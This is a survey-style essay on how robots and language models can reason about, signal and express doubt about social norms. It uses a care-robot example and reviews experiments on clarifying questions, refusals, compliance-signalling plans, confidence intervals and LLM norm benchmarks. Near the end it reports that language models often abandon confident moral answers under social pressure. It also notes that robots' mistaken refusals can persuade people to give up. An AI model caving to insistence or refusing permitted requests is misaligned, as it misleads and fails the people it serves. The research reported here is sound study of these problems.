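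Before the second video, participants clearly thought that knocking over a computer would be wrong and that Pepper would agree. Afterwards, both ratings rose more in the "knock over" group than in the "inspect" group. The difference was about one standard deviation, which psychologists consider large, but with so few participants it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.6. The Bayes factors were about 310 for participants' own judgement and 331 for their view of Pepper's.

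Participants in the written studies imagined giving the order themselves, while those who saw the videos watched someone else give it, and ratings changed by similar amounts. Jackson and Williams treat this as preliminary evidence that a robot's question can influence bystanders as much as the person it is talking to. If so, a care robot's question to its patient could affect a visitor who overhears it.

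### What the ratings can show

A robot's clarifying question can suggest that it is willing to act. Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's view that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to ask only for relevant, needed information. A robot that would refuse to destroy either of two computers has no need to know which one the person means, so if it asks, people reasonably conclude that it is ready to destroy one of them. A later refusal only partly corrects this, because a robot that refuses to destroy the computer on the left might still be willing to destroy the one on the right.

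It is less clear why participants then judged the act more permissible. Jackson and Williams suggest that people may have decided that damaging important equipment is acceptable, that these computers were not important after all, or that the robot's creator had a good reason for making it able to knock over computers. Only the first conclusion would weaken the norm, since the other two change what people believe about the facts, and the ratings can't distinguish between them. People also rated only a single act by a robot, straight after the conversation. Nobody has measured how long the change lasts or whether it affects how people behave.

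The person's request is another possible cause. Anyone who watches someone calmly tell a robot to knock over a computer might infer that knocking it over is fine, whatever the robot replies. The control group in the 2019 experiment doesn't rule this out, because it heard a different request.

The 2022 experiment deals with part of this problem. All 80 participants watched the same person, alone in an office, tell Pepper to steal "the cash box" for him as a bonus. For one group, Pepper asked whether he meant the green box or the red one, and for the other, it said it could steal neither because stealing is forbidden. The people who heard the question judged the theft more permissible (Bayes factor 19) and were far more likely to think Pepper considered it permissible (Bayes factor about 12,900). Since the request was the same, the difference must have come from Pepper's reply. But participants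 gave no ratings before the reply, so the refusal may have lowered the ratings instead of the question raising them.

### The robot was unsure which computer, not whether it was allowed

The robot in these experiments was unsure which object the person meant, which is a doubt about facts rather than norms. Jackson and Williams modeled its lines on the dialogue systems of the time. When a phrase such as "the computer" fitted two objects, those systems asked which one was meant before checking whether the action was allowed. The fault was that they applied moral rules only after the person answered, so even a robot with sound rules would have asked.

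The experiments therefore don't show that a robot weakens a norm by voicing doubt about it. Unlike "Am I allowed to knock over a computer?", the question "Should I knock over the left one or the right one?" assumes that the robot has permission. Asking whether the act is allowed might still mislead listeners about how settled the norm is, but nobody has tested this.

A robot with real doubt about a norm should therefore settle whether it may act before it asks how. Suppose the patient tells her care robot to "read him my results", and the robot is unsure whether the man at the door may hear any results at all. If it asks "The blood test or the scan?", it makes the same mistake as the robot with the computers.

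Jackson and Williams built this order of reasoning into DIARC, a software architecture for controlling robots. When a command has several possible meanings, the robot simulates each one and checks whether it is feasible and whether it involves anything forbidden. What it does next depends on how many meanings pass:

- If several pass, the robot asks which of those the person meant and leaves out the rest.
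- If only one passes, the robot announces that it is assuming this meaning and carries it out.
- If none passes, the robot explains why it can't do any of them.

In one demonstration, someone tells the robot to get "the vase" when there are two, one plastic and one so fragile that the robot has a rule against fetching it. The robot replies that it assumes the person wants the plastic vase and that it cannot get the other one. When told to destroy "the notebook", it explains that it can't destroy either notebook because destroying things is forbidden.

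This approach works well for a robot that knows its norms. But it classifies each meaning as either permitted or forbidden, even when the robot is only 60% confident that a meaning is permitted. If the robot treats such a meaning as permitted, its question may wrongly imply that the action is allowed. If it treats the meaning as forbidden, it may announce a prohibition that doesn't exist or act on a different meaning that the person never intended. A robot with doubts would need a third category for uncertain meanings and would have to ask separately whether they are allowed.

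### When a robot should refuse

Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, argue that people should have no objection to a robot refusing a task it is unable to do, and that the unease about robots that say "no" is really about their other reasons for refusing. They set out five things a robot should check before it accepts a command:

1. whether it knows how to do the task
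2. whether it is physically able to
3. whether it can do the task now, given its other goals
4. whether its role obliges it to obey this person
5. whether the action would violate a norm.

A robot fails the fourth check if it follows any stranger who says "follow me". It fails the fifth if a builder asks for one more plank and it rips a board off the neighbour's fence.

A robot that cannot settle the fifth check may still be able to refuse on the basis of the fourth. The care robot may not know whether the patient's brother is allowed to hear about her medicines, but it can be confident that, as a visitor, he has no authority to order it to tell him. It can refuse for that reason without deciding whether the norm allows him to be told.

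People seem to take a robot's refusals seriously. Briggs and colleagues review experiments in which participants told Nao, a small humanoid robot, to knock over towers of coloured cans, including a red one they had just seen it finish building. Nao protested whenever someone chose the red tower, showed signs of distress if they persisted, and gave in after three repeated requests. Nearly all the participants who had not left the red tower until last switched to another tower when Nao protested. Between a third and a half ended the task before Nao ran out of protests. A person was secretly controlling Nao, so the results don't show whether robots can tell when to refuse.

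If a refusal is this persuasive, people may also give way when the robot is wrong to refuse. The patient's husband, for example, might leave without information that she wanted him to have.

A refusal doesn't have to end the conversation, though. In a demonstration Briggs and colleagues describe, someone tells a Nao robot standing on a desk to walk forward. Its sensors detect no support ahead, so it refuses and explains why. When the person repeats the order, the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it, and it agrees to walk. By giving a reason, the robot lets the person know what is missing, much as a question would have. The care robot could likewise tell the brother that it can't discuss the medicines without his sister's permission, and if she is within earshot, she can give it.

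But the brother could also reply, "She told me it's fine." The robot would then be in doubt again, because it would have to decide whether to believe him, as Nao did before accepting the promise to catch it.

### What a refusal should mention

A robot may have more than one reason to refuse a command. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues studied commands that were both wrong and difficult for the robot in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025). In their videos, a person tells a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. Pushing was the easiest action for the robot and throwing the hardest. The request was least wrong when the cup was empty, worse when it was full of water, and worst when it was full of hot coffee.

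Each of the 97 participants saw three of the nine combinations. After each one they watched four versions of the robot's refusal and chose the one they preferred, which gave 291 choices in all:

| What the refusal mentioned | Choices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The norm only | 132 | 45% |
| The norm and the robot's likely failure | 126 | 43% |
| No reason | 20 | 7% |
| The robot's likely failure only | 13 | 4% |

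These preferences hardly changed with how wrong or difficult the request was. Participants chose a response that mentioned the norm nearly nine times in ten. A robot that mentions only its poor aim suggests that it would throw the coffee if it could. Jackson and Williams found that a badly placed question implies the same kind of willingness. Participants disagreed about whether the robot should also mention its abilities. Some thought them irrelevant when the request was wrong. Others wanted the fullest explanation, or hoped that people would stop asking if they knew the robot was bound to fail.

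In the experiment, the robot expressed doubt only about its performance. In the versions that mentioned likely failure, Nao put its chance of failing at 10%, 50% or 100%. When it mentioned the norm, it was always certain that the action would be wrong to some degree. Participants agreed, and rated even the requests with the empty cup 4.7 out of 7 for wrongness. Hanson and colleagues had also told them in advance which actions the robot found difficult, so what it said about its abilities was not new to them. Such information might be more useful in a real home.

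People want a refusal to mention the norm, but a robot that thinks there is a 40% chance an action is forbidden can't truthfully say "That would be wrong." If it says so anyway, it may teach the listener a norm that doesn't exist. A more honest refusal would cite something the robot is sure of, such as not having permission from anyone with the authority to give it.

The tone of a refusal matters as well. Briggs and colleagues report an experiment in which 58 people watched videos of Pepper with two people learning a board game. While one player is out of the room, the other asks Pepper either for a hint on how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent player's wallet. Pepper replies with either a mild question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or a rebuke telling the player that the request is wrong.

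Participants thought the rebuke was too harsh for the hint, and they liked Pepper less after hearing it. They thought the mild question was not harsh enough for the wallet, but the evidence for this was weaker and Pepper's likeability did not clearly suffer. Briggs and colleagues conclude that an uncertain robot may do better to choose the milder reply, at least for likeability. In a follow-up with 118 people, men liked a male-presenting robot more after a strong refusal but a female-presenting one less, so a robot can't choose the right tone from the seriousness of the norm alone.

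### Wording a question so that it upholds the norm

The wallet experiment also offers the best available answer to the claim that questions weaken norms. Pepper's mild reply was a question, yet participants' judgements of whether it could permissibly comply depended only on what the player had asked for. After the earlier studies, the researchers had thought that the reply might matter too. They suspect it made no difference because neither reply suggested that Pepper would eventually comply. If they are right, people respond to implied willingness to comply, not to the question itself. But Pepper's question was a polite way to express disapproval rather than real doubt.

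A robot should refuse a command when it is confident that obeying would violate a norm. If it also refuses whenever it is unsure, it gives up many actions that were permitted. Briggs and colleagues accept this, and write that a robot may need to soften its response, look for more evidence or ask clarifying questions if it is unsure whether there is a violation, how strong the norm is or what the person intended.

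Suppose the patient's brother has asked about her medicines. The robot has permission to tell only her husband, so it goes to ask her in private. It could ask:

> "Should I tell your brother about all your tablets, or only the ones for your heart?"

This assumes that her brother may hear something, and she would have to reject the whole idea in order to stop it. The robot could instead ask:

> "I keep your medicines private, and you have only said that I may tell your husband. Your brother is asking about them. Do you want me to tell him anything?"

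The second version begins with the norm, states exactly where the robot's permission ends, and makes it easy for her to say no. It also describes the doubt accurately, because the robot is sure that her medicines are private unless she decides otherwise, and unsure only whether she would make an exception for her brother. If the robot also doubted the general rule, it couldn't honestly begin this way and would have to ask a more open question, such as whether she minds her family knowing what she takes.

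Nobody has tested wordings like these with a robot that is really unsure about a norm. In the closest proposal, Williams and colleagues suggested that a robot might ask "Do you really want me to destroy a computer?" but left the effect of such replies to future research.

If even a careful question does some damage to the norm, that damage adds to the penalty for asking. In the earlier example with the care robot, asking was the best option when the robot's confidence was between 0.63 and 0.97. Doubling the penalty from 0.2 to 0.4 narrows this range to 0.74 to 0.95, and once the penalty exceeds about 0.73, the robot should never ask. So if the critics are right, a robot has reason to ask less often, but to stop asking altogether only if the damage is severe.

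### Acting in a way that looks permitted

The other argument against voicing doubt concerns people who see only part of what a robot does. Benn and Grastien (2021), in *Reducing moral ambiguity in partially observed human–robot interactions*, point out that such observers may be unsure whether the robot's actions are morally permissible, and that this uncertainty has serious consequences. Grastien, Benn and Thiebaux (2021), in *Computing Plans that Signal Normative Compliance*, argue that a robot should choose courses of action that are unambiguously permitted, not merely permitted, so that someone who saw only part of them would still conclude that the whole was allowed. Otherwise the observer may stop trusting the robot or intervene unnecessarily, which could be dangerous.

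For example, a care robot that reads out the medicine list in front of the patient asks no questions and, unlike a robot that refuses, completes its task.

### The delivery example

Grastien and colleagues illustrate the idea with a delivery truck that must take a package from D to T and return to D at the lowest cost. The truck may cross an area called C only when it is not carrying the package. It can send messages from three places, B1, B2 and B3, at a cost of 0.1 per message. Each message gives the truck's location but not the time or its direction of travel. The observer receives the messages after the truck returns, in the order the truck sent them.

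The most efficient route crosses C in both directions, but it is forbidden because the truck would carry the package through C on the way out. The most efficient permitted plan is to go out by B1 and return through C. However, a message from B1 doesn't reassure the observer, because the truck might have carried the package out through C and come home by B1.

The route by B2 and B3 is less efficient but solves this problem. If the observer receives a message from B2 and then one from B3, the truck was heading towards T when it sent them, because a truck returning along the same road would have passed B3 first.

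The algorithm finds such a plan in four steps:

1. Find the cheapest permitted plan.
2. Find the cheapest forbidden plan that would look the same to the observer.
3. Subtract the cost of the permitted plan from the cost of the forbidden one. If the difference reaches a chosen threshold, use the permitted plan.
4. Otherwise, rule out every plan that would give the observer the same messages, and start again.

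In symbols, a permitted plan πp is acceptable if

cost(πi) − cost(πp) ≥ δ,

where πi is the cheapest forbidden plan that matches it and δ is the threshold. The idea is that a robot would break the rule only to save money or effort. If the forbidden plan that fits the messages costs clearly more than the permitted one, a sensible rule-breaker would not have chosen it, so the observer can dismiss it.

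To illustrate the steps, suppose a one-way trip is 2 units long through C, 3 through B1, and 3.5 through B2 and B3. C lies halfway along its road, B2 is 1 unit from D, and B3 is 1 unit from T. The truck sends at most one message each time it passes a place, and the threshold is 1.

| Round | Messages received | Cheapest permitted plan | Cheapest forbidden plan with the same messages | Difference |
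|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Out by B1, back through C: 5.0 | Through C both ways: 4.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | B1 | Out by B1, back through C: 5.1 | Out through C, back by B1: 5.1 | 0 |
| 3 | B2 | Out by B2 and B3, back through C: 5.6 | Out through C, back by B3 and B2: 5.6 | 0 |
| 4 | B3 | Out by B2 and B3, back through C: 5.6 | Out through C, back by B3 and B2: 5.6 | 0 |
| 5 | B2, then B3 | Out by B2 and B3, back through C: 5.7 | The same trip as in round 4, plus a detour to B2 first: 7.7 | 2.0 |

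The algorithm rejects the first four plans and accepts the fifth. A truck that broke the rule could send the same two messages only by driving to B2 and back before setting off through C, which would defeat the purpose of the short cut. Making the truck's compliance visible raises the plan's cost from 5.0 to 5.7.

### Why an acceptable plan can be hard to find

Grastien and colleagues report that deciding whether any acceptable plan exists is EXPSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the length of the input.

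Part of the reason is that the planner has to consider the observer's point of view. If it describes the world with n yes-or-no facts, such as whether the truck is at B1 and whether it still has the package, there can be up to 2ⁿ situations. The planner can find a permitted route by following one course of events at a time. To find out whether a route is ambiguous, however, it may have to keep track of every situation that a rule-breaking truck could be in, given the messages so far, and the most efficient way of reaching each one. With only 30 facts, there could be more than a billion situations to track. The algorithm may also have to reject a great many sets of messages before it finds one that works.

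The result describes the worst case, and small problems like the truck's are easy to solve. A robot in a busy household might still fail to find an acceptable plan before it has to act, or no such plan may exist. If the truck couldn't send messages, every permitted trip would look the same as the forbidden one, and the truck would have to explain its behavior in some other way.

### What the observer has to know

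The signal works only if the observer knows the rule, the possible routes and roughly what each one costs, and believes that the truck tries to keep its costs down. If she suspects that someone has paid the driver's company to take the package through C, the length of the detour won't reassure her.

A delivery company can meet these conditions more easily than a home can. It is hard to say what a care robot would save by revealing a patient's secrets, so a neighbour has no obvious way to work out which forbidden plans would be irrational. Seeing the patient nod can still reassure her, but that is because the nod shows permission, not because of any difference in cost.

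### Signals of compliance when the robot itself is unsure

Compliance signalling removes the observer's doubt, but it works only if the robot has none itself. The algorithm first finds the most efficient permitted plan, which a robot can't do if it doesn't know which plans are permitted.

Suppose the truck is only 60% confident that it may cross C when it is empty. If it acts as if it were certain, it will go out by B2 and B3, return through C and send its two messages. An observer who reads the rule the same way will conclude that the truck complied. If the rule bans the truck from C altogether, the truck has broken it and given the observer a reason not to check. She would have been better off with her original doubt. The truck could have avoided this by voicing its uncertainty or by refusing to cross C.

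The truck could also look for a plan that is permitted under every interpretation of the rule it considers plausible. It could go out by B2 and B3 and return by B1, avoiding C. Not counting messages, this would cost 6.5 instead of 5.5. The truck would still not know how the rule applies to empty vehicles, but its uncertainty would no longer matter. Similarly, when the brother asks about the medicines, the care robot can offer to take him to his sister, if she is willing to see him, so that she can tell him herself. The robot then discloses nothing and doesn't have to decide what her permission covers.

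The most attractive alternative to voicing doubt is to choose an action that every plausible interpretation of the norms allows, because nobody has to answer a question and the person may still get what they came for. No such action exists when the neighbour is on the phone to an ambulance crew and the patient is too confused to speak for herself, because speaking and staying silent would each violate a norm. Even a delay while the robot looks for a supervisor may cause harm. The robot then has to compare how likely each action is to be permitted, which requires a way of estimating its confidence about norms.

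## How a robot can compute its confidence that an action is permitted

When a robot says it is 60% sure that an action is permitted, the number sounds like the result of a careful check, so a badly computed figure can mislead people more than silence would. Researchers have modelled doubt about norms with single probabilities, intervals and rules that have exceptions, and each kind of model lets a robot report something different.

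### A single probability

The simplest model gives each action a probability of being permitted. *Mechanical Conscience* uses such probabilities in a filter that sits between a robot's planner and its motors. The planner proposes an action, and the filter searches for one that is close to the proposal but breaks norms as little as possible. It chooses the action u that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + ηΨ(u).

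Here u₀ is the proposed action, Ψ(u) adds up how badly u violates each norm, weighted by the norm's importance, and η sets how much violations count.

To handle doubt, the filter uses a classifier that assigns probabilities to "permitted" and "forbidden". Uncertainty is 1 minus the larger of the two:

Ω = 1 − max(p(permitted), p(forbidden)).

The filter then replaces Ψ with Ψ + ρΩ, where ρ sets how strongly the robot avoids actions it is unsure about.

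Suppose the patient's brother asks the care robot about her medicines, and the planner proposes reading him the list. The classifier gives this a 0.6 probability of being permitted, so Ω is 0.4. The robot could instead offer to take him to his sister. This carries a penalty of 0.3 for departing from the plan, but the classifier gives it a 0.98 probability of being permitted, so Ω is 0.02. If η and ρ are both 1 and neither action counts as a violation, the total penalty is 0.4 for reading the list and 0.32 for the offer, so the robot makes the offer. If ρ is 0.5, the totals are 0.2 and 0.31, so the robot reads the list.

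In both cases the robot's doubt affects the calculation, but the robot doesn't tell anyone about it. When ρ is high, the robot chooses a plainly permitted action, as critics of disclosure recommend. When ρ is low, it acts despite its doubt.

To disclose its doubt, a robot should report the probability that an action is permitted rather than Ω. Ω is 0.3 both when the robot is 70% sure that the action is permitted and when it is 70% sure that the action is forbidden. A low Ω could therefore reassure people even when the action is almost certainly a violation.

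*Mechanical Conscience* gives supervisors one figure to audit while the robot works, a running total of penalties called "mechanical guilt", in which later penalties count for less. But this total combines penalties for uncertainty with penalties for violations. If ρ is 1 and all penalties count equally, ten harmless actions with Ω at 0.3 add 3 to the total, as does one clear violation with a penalty of 3. A supervisor would need separate totals to tell whether a robot is often uncertain or is violating norms.

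The evidence for the filter comes from small simulations. In one, four agents moving around a shared space had to keep a minimum distance from each other. The full version of the filter cut near-collisions from 18.7% of time steps to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. Because the agents had an exact distance rule, the result shows that the filter can enforce a known norm, but not how well it works when there is uncertainty about the norm. The framework also assumes that designers can specify the norms in advance, and it leaves open where the classifier's probabilities would come from.

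### An interval shows how much evidence there is

The same probability can rest on two observations or two thousand. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017) distinguish these cases in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* by attaching an interval to each norm. They write each norm in deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, forbidden or permissible, and state the context in which it holds. In one of their examples, the obligation to be quiet in a library has the interval [0.9, 1], meaning that strong evidence supports it, while the prohibition on talking there has the interval [0.3, 0.6], meaning that there is little evidence either way.

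The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for reasoning with incomplete evidence. It distributes a total "mass" of 1 over the possible answers and can leave some of it uncommitted. The lower end of the interval, called belief, is the mass that supports "permitted". The upper end, called plausibility, is 1 minus the mass that supports "forbidden".

Suppose the care robot has some evidence that the patient's brother is allowed to hear about her medicines. It assigns 0.5 to "permitted" and 0.1 to "forbidden", and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. Belief is 0.5 and plausibility is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the interval is [0.5, 0.9].

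Suppose a robot in another home has learned from hundreds of similar cases. It assigns 0.69 to "permitted" and 0.29 to "forbidden", leaving only 0.02 uncommitted, so its interval is [0.69, 0.71].

The two robots should signal their uncertainty differently, even though both intervals have a midpoint of 0.7. If they reported only the midpoint, people would hear the same thing from both, and the filter in *Mechanical Conscience* would treat them alike because Ω is 0.3 for both. The robot with little evidence could say, "I don't know much about whether your brother may hear this." A few more observations might settle the matter. The robot with hundreds of cases could say, "I know a lot about cases like this, and they go both ways." More such cases would hardly change its estimate, so it needs something new, such as the patient's own answer. The interval also affects what the robot should do.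 In the earlier calculation, a confidence of 0.7 was a reason to ask, but an interval from 0.5 to 0.9 includes values at which the robot should refrain.

Ordinary probability theory can make the same distinction if the robot keeps a distribution instead of one number. Seven permissions in ten cases and 700 in 1,000 both give an estimate of 0.7, but the second distribution is far narrower. Dempster-Shafer theory has the advantage that the robot doesn't need to assume anything before it sees evidence. It can start at [0, 1], which represents knowing nothing.

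### Learning an interval from people's answers

Sarathy and colleagues tested their method on human data. They showed 360 people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library and a boardroom, and asked them whether various actions were permitted, prescribed or prohibited there. The learning algorithm takes the answers about permission one person at a time and updates both ends of the interval:

new value = p₁ × old value + p₂ × answer.

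The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. A plain "yes" counts as 1 and a plain "no" counts as 0. Suppose p₂ is 0.1 and the robot starts with the interval [0, 1]. A "yes" moves the interval to [0.1, 1], and a "no" then moves it to [0.09, 0.9]. With these weights, each answer reduces the interval's width by a tenth, from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81, whether or not people agree.

The width therefore depends on how many answers the robot has received, and the position depends on what those answers were. This lets the robot report a lack of evidence separately from disagreement among people.

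Sarathy and colleagues then simulated two agents that walked from a library into a boardroom and learned norms on the way. One always knew which room it was in. The other was unsure near the doorway. These are some of the intervals they learned for whether an action is permitted:

| Action | Share of people who said it was permitted | Agent sure of the room | Agent unsure near the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
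| Reading in the library | 1.00 | 0.63 to 1.00 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
| Talking in the library | 0.42 | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Walking in the library | 0.91 | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Walking in the boardroom | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| Drinking in the library | No data | 0 to 1 | 0.29 to 0.89 |

For all ten norms with human data, the intervals of the agent that had information about its location contained the share of people who said "permitted". The other agent's intervals contained that share for only four norms, although two of the other six missed it by just 0.01.

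The unsure agent's intervals were also narrower in most cases, because it counted what it saw near the doorway as evidence about both rooms and so had more data for each. This made it appear more confident even though it knew less. It would report good evidence that talking in the library is probably fine, when most people had said it wasn't. It also narrowed its interval for drinking in the library without any data from the library, while the other agent correctly stayed at [0, 1]. These are single runs of a simulation, but they show that a narrow interval is trustworthy only if the robot has assigned its evidence to the right context. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that an agent could find such errors by comparing its intervals with what people say.

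### What the number measures

The intervals estimate the share of people who consider an action permitted, not the probability that it is permitted. Suppose an action counts as permitted when most of a community allows it, and 42 out of 100 randomly chosen members allow talking in the library. If every possible share was equally likely beforehand, the probability that most of the community allows it is about 5%. If 420 out of 1,000 allow it, the probability is practically zero. A robot that said "I am 42% sure that you may talk here" would greatly understate how sure it is that talking is not permitted. It should say that most people here would probably object.

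Fuzzy logic produces a third kind of number, which describes how well a vague word fits. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) presents a robot control system that uses fuzzy logic to handle vague norms, such as keeping an adequate distance during a conversation. In the paper's illustration, a distance of two metres counts as "medium" to degree 0.7 and as "low" to degree 0.5. These degrees add up to 1.2, so they can't be the probabilities of two exclusive possibilities. A robot can be certain of the distance even when "medium" fits only partly. If it displayed "0.7" without explanation, people would probably take that as the chance that the robot is standing in the right place.

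### Rules with exceptions

A robot can also represent a person's permissions without numbers. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes a system that works out from a person's statements whether an action is permitted or forbidden, even when the statements conflict.

Under the default rule for private information, which forbids whatever the system cannot prove permitted, a stated permission counts as proof unless a prohibition defeats it. That can happen in two ways:

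- The person later states a prohibition that is at least as broad as the permission.
- The person states, at any time, a prohibition that covers the action but is narrower than the permission or only partly overlaps with it.

Suppose Karli says, "Do not share my medical records", and later adds, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." The later permission is narrower than the prohibition, so it creates an exception. But if she first says, "You must share my health conditions with my children", and later says, "Do not share my medical records", her children lose their access.

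Karli may have meant that, or she may have been thinking about her employer and assumed that her children were still allowed to know. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that inferring what someone believes from what she has said is only "an estimation". But their logic cannot include that doubt in its conclusion, so it produces the answer "forbidden" as firmly as if Karli had mentioned her children by name.

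The system's replies also don't show when permission is uncertain. Olson and colleagues built the system into SocialBot, a program that answers questions about its users' preferences. SocialBot replies "I don't know" if it has no information about a preference, and "Sorry I can't say" if it has the information but cannot prove that sharing it is permitted. It gives the second reply whether the user has forbidden sharing or has never mentioned it, so the person asking may wrongly conclude that the user is keeping a secret. For simple acts such as walking or sitting, Olson and colleagues suggest the opposite default, under which anything not provably forbidden is permitted. The designer's choice of default therefore settles every case the user hasn't addressed.

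SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues, which covered every type of conflict between norms. But Olson and colleagues constructed the dialogues and labelled the correct answers themselves. In one dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda, then adds, "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates" and "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the answer labelled correct is "I can't say." Plato might well have meant the second statement as an exception allowing SocialBot to tell Socrates about juice. The perfect score shows that SocialBot applies its rules consistently, but not that the people who made the statements would agree with its answers.

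A small change would let such a system disclose its doubt. It already records which statements it used, so a care robot could say of its patient, "She has told me I may", "She has asked me not to" or "She hasn't said." It could also tell her when an answer depended on resolving a conflict between two of her statements. These messages don't require a number, and they would help her more than "60% sure" because they tell her what to clarify.

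### A car that behaves correctly with low confidence

A robot can follow every norm and still have low confidence. *Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) shows this with a simulated self-driving car. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions it expects to bring about the outcomes it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. In this version, the car's preferences depend on the legal context. It normally may not cross a solid centre line, but if it hears a siren, it should cross to let an emergency vehicle pass, even if other drivers honk.

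Constant and colleagues ran the simulation under seven conditions, with ten decisions in each. With a solid line and no siren, the car correctly stayed in its lane, but its confidence remained low throughout. With a dashed line and no siren, it changed lanes legally, again with low confidence. With a solid line and a siren, it crossed the line despite the honking, and its confidence rose sharply.

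The car's confidence is therefore not the probability that its action is permitted. It measures how clearly one course of action seems better than the others. Constant and colleagues explain that it stays low without a siren because the car is still unsure whether there is an emergency. Yet the car starts with only a 12.5% probability of an emergency, and it expects the siren to indicate the situation correctly 87.5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one moment of silence lowers the probability of an emergency to

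(0.125 × 0.125) / (0.125 × 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.875) = 0.02,

provided that the situation does not change in the meantime. Staying in the lane is then almost certainly the right thing to do.

Constant and colleagues regard the low confidence as useful vigilance, because it keeps the car ready to respond to a siren. That is reasonable if only the car uses the number, but they also propose showing it to other drivers with a coloured light on the roof. A car that obeyed the lane rules all day would then signal low confidence for most of its journey. Other drivers might think it was about to swerve, or learn to ignore the light. A light showing the probability that the car's next move was permitted would be more informative.

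Constant and colleagues set the car's preferences and probabilities by hand for this one task, so the simulation shows that the mechanism can work but not how a robot would learn the norms of a real road.

### How well language models judge norms

Designers could use a language model as the classifier instead of specifying each norm by hand. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested how well such models predict what people consider appropriate. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In 2023, 555 people in the United States had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), with about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers asked each model to predict each scenario's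 average rating, repeated the question five times and averaged the answers.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any of the 555 participants did. In a second round in August 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 better than 97.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96%.

The comparison gives the models an advantage, because they had to predict the group's average while people gave their own opinions. Strimling and colleagues reply that people judging what is appropriate are largely estimating a shared standard. Still, the results show that language models encode a lot of information about everyday American norms.

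Some of the models' errors were large, however. GPT-4.5 predicted that people would rate reading in church 2.73, but they rated it 6.43. It predicted 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72. The models' errors were also correlated, so a robot can't safely use agreement among several models as its measure of confidence.

An average rating also leaves out how much people disagree. An average of 4.5 could mean that everyone found a behaviour slightly questionable, or that half found it perfectly fine and half found it outrageous. A robot would need the spread of the ratings to describe its uncertainty correctly.

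Knowing a norm is also different from noticing that it applies. *EgoNormia* (2025), a test built from about 1,000 first-person video clips in 100 settings, asks models what they should do, which hints that a norm might matter. *NormAct* gives no such hint. It sets a model an ordinary goal in one of 550 simulated scenes, and the model can reach that goal by either following or breaking an unstated norm. For example, it can get to a destination across a road by using the crosswalk or by walking straight over.

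*NormAct* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Without guidance, the models achieved the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They did better when the prompt named a broad category such as traffic rules, and better still when it stated the exact rule. Describing the relevant objects and their positions helped Gemini 3 Pro more than giving it five general norms retrieved from a database of 150,000 entries, even though the description mentioned no norm. This suggests that the models failed mainly because they did not notice what mattered in the scene.

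*NormAct* shows that a robot would have to compute its confidence for every plan, including those that seem to involve no norm, without waiting for someone to ask "Is this allowed?" But *NormAct* records only whether a model complied, so it doesn't show whether the models were uncertain when they broke a norm.

### Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

None of these tests measures calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study that measured it. The language models, like people, were on average more confident than accurate, though models that reason before answering gave more nuanced estimates. The tasks were general and did not focus on norms.

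Calibration may be worse for norms, especially disputed ones. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied how language models and people decide which patient should receive a kidney, and whether they remain undecided. The models could appear to agree with people in clear cases but differed sharply in contested ones. A test made up mostly of clear cases would therefore be misleading about how a robot handles contested cases, where it most needs to express doubt.

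High confidence may also be less stable for moral questions than for factual ones. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested how models respond to social pressure, such as an appeal to authority or to majority opinion. When models had first answered with more than 90% confidence, they yielded to the pressure in 41.2% of moral cases and 19.3% of factual ones. The paper calls this analysis exploratory, and the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.078 in a test across six models). If the result holds up, a care robot that was 95% sure it should keep a patient's medicines private might change its mind when her brother insisted that any doctor would tell him. A robot should sometimes change its mind, since a doctor's word can be good evidence. But if it gives way merely because someone insists, its original 95% would have been a poor guide for the patient to what it would do.

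Researchers could test calibration directly with the data that Strimling and colleagues used. For each scenario, they could ask a model how likely it is that at least 70% of the raters put the behaviour in the upper half of the scale, then compare the model's stated confidence with how often it was right. They would have to decide in advance how much agreement counts as permission, and report disputed scenarios separately so that good results on easy scenarios did not hide errors on the disputed ones.

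### What a high score leaves out

Even a robot that passed this test would have data only on how people had judged the behaviour. Critics of norm-compliant robots point out that the norms people report may be biased, outdated or less popular than they seem, and each of these problems affects a robot's confidence differently.

A norm is biased if it comes from one group and the robot applies it to another. Suppose a company in western Europe asks its staff how a robot receptionist should behave, and they say it should ask visitors to uncover their faces. The robot will then confidently ask a Muslim woman who covers her face for religious reasons to uncover it. The robot is right about what the staff expect, but its confidence doesn't account for whether their norm should apply to her. If the company checks the robot's calibration against answers from the same staff, it won't detect this problem.

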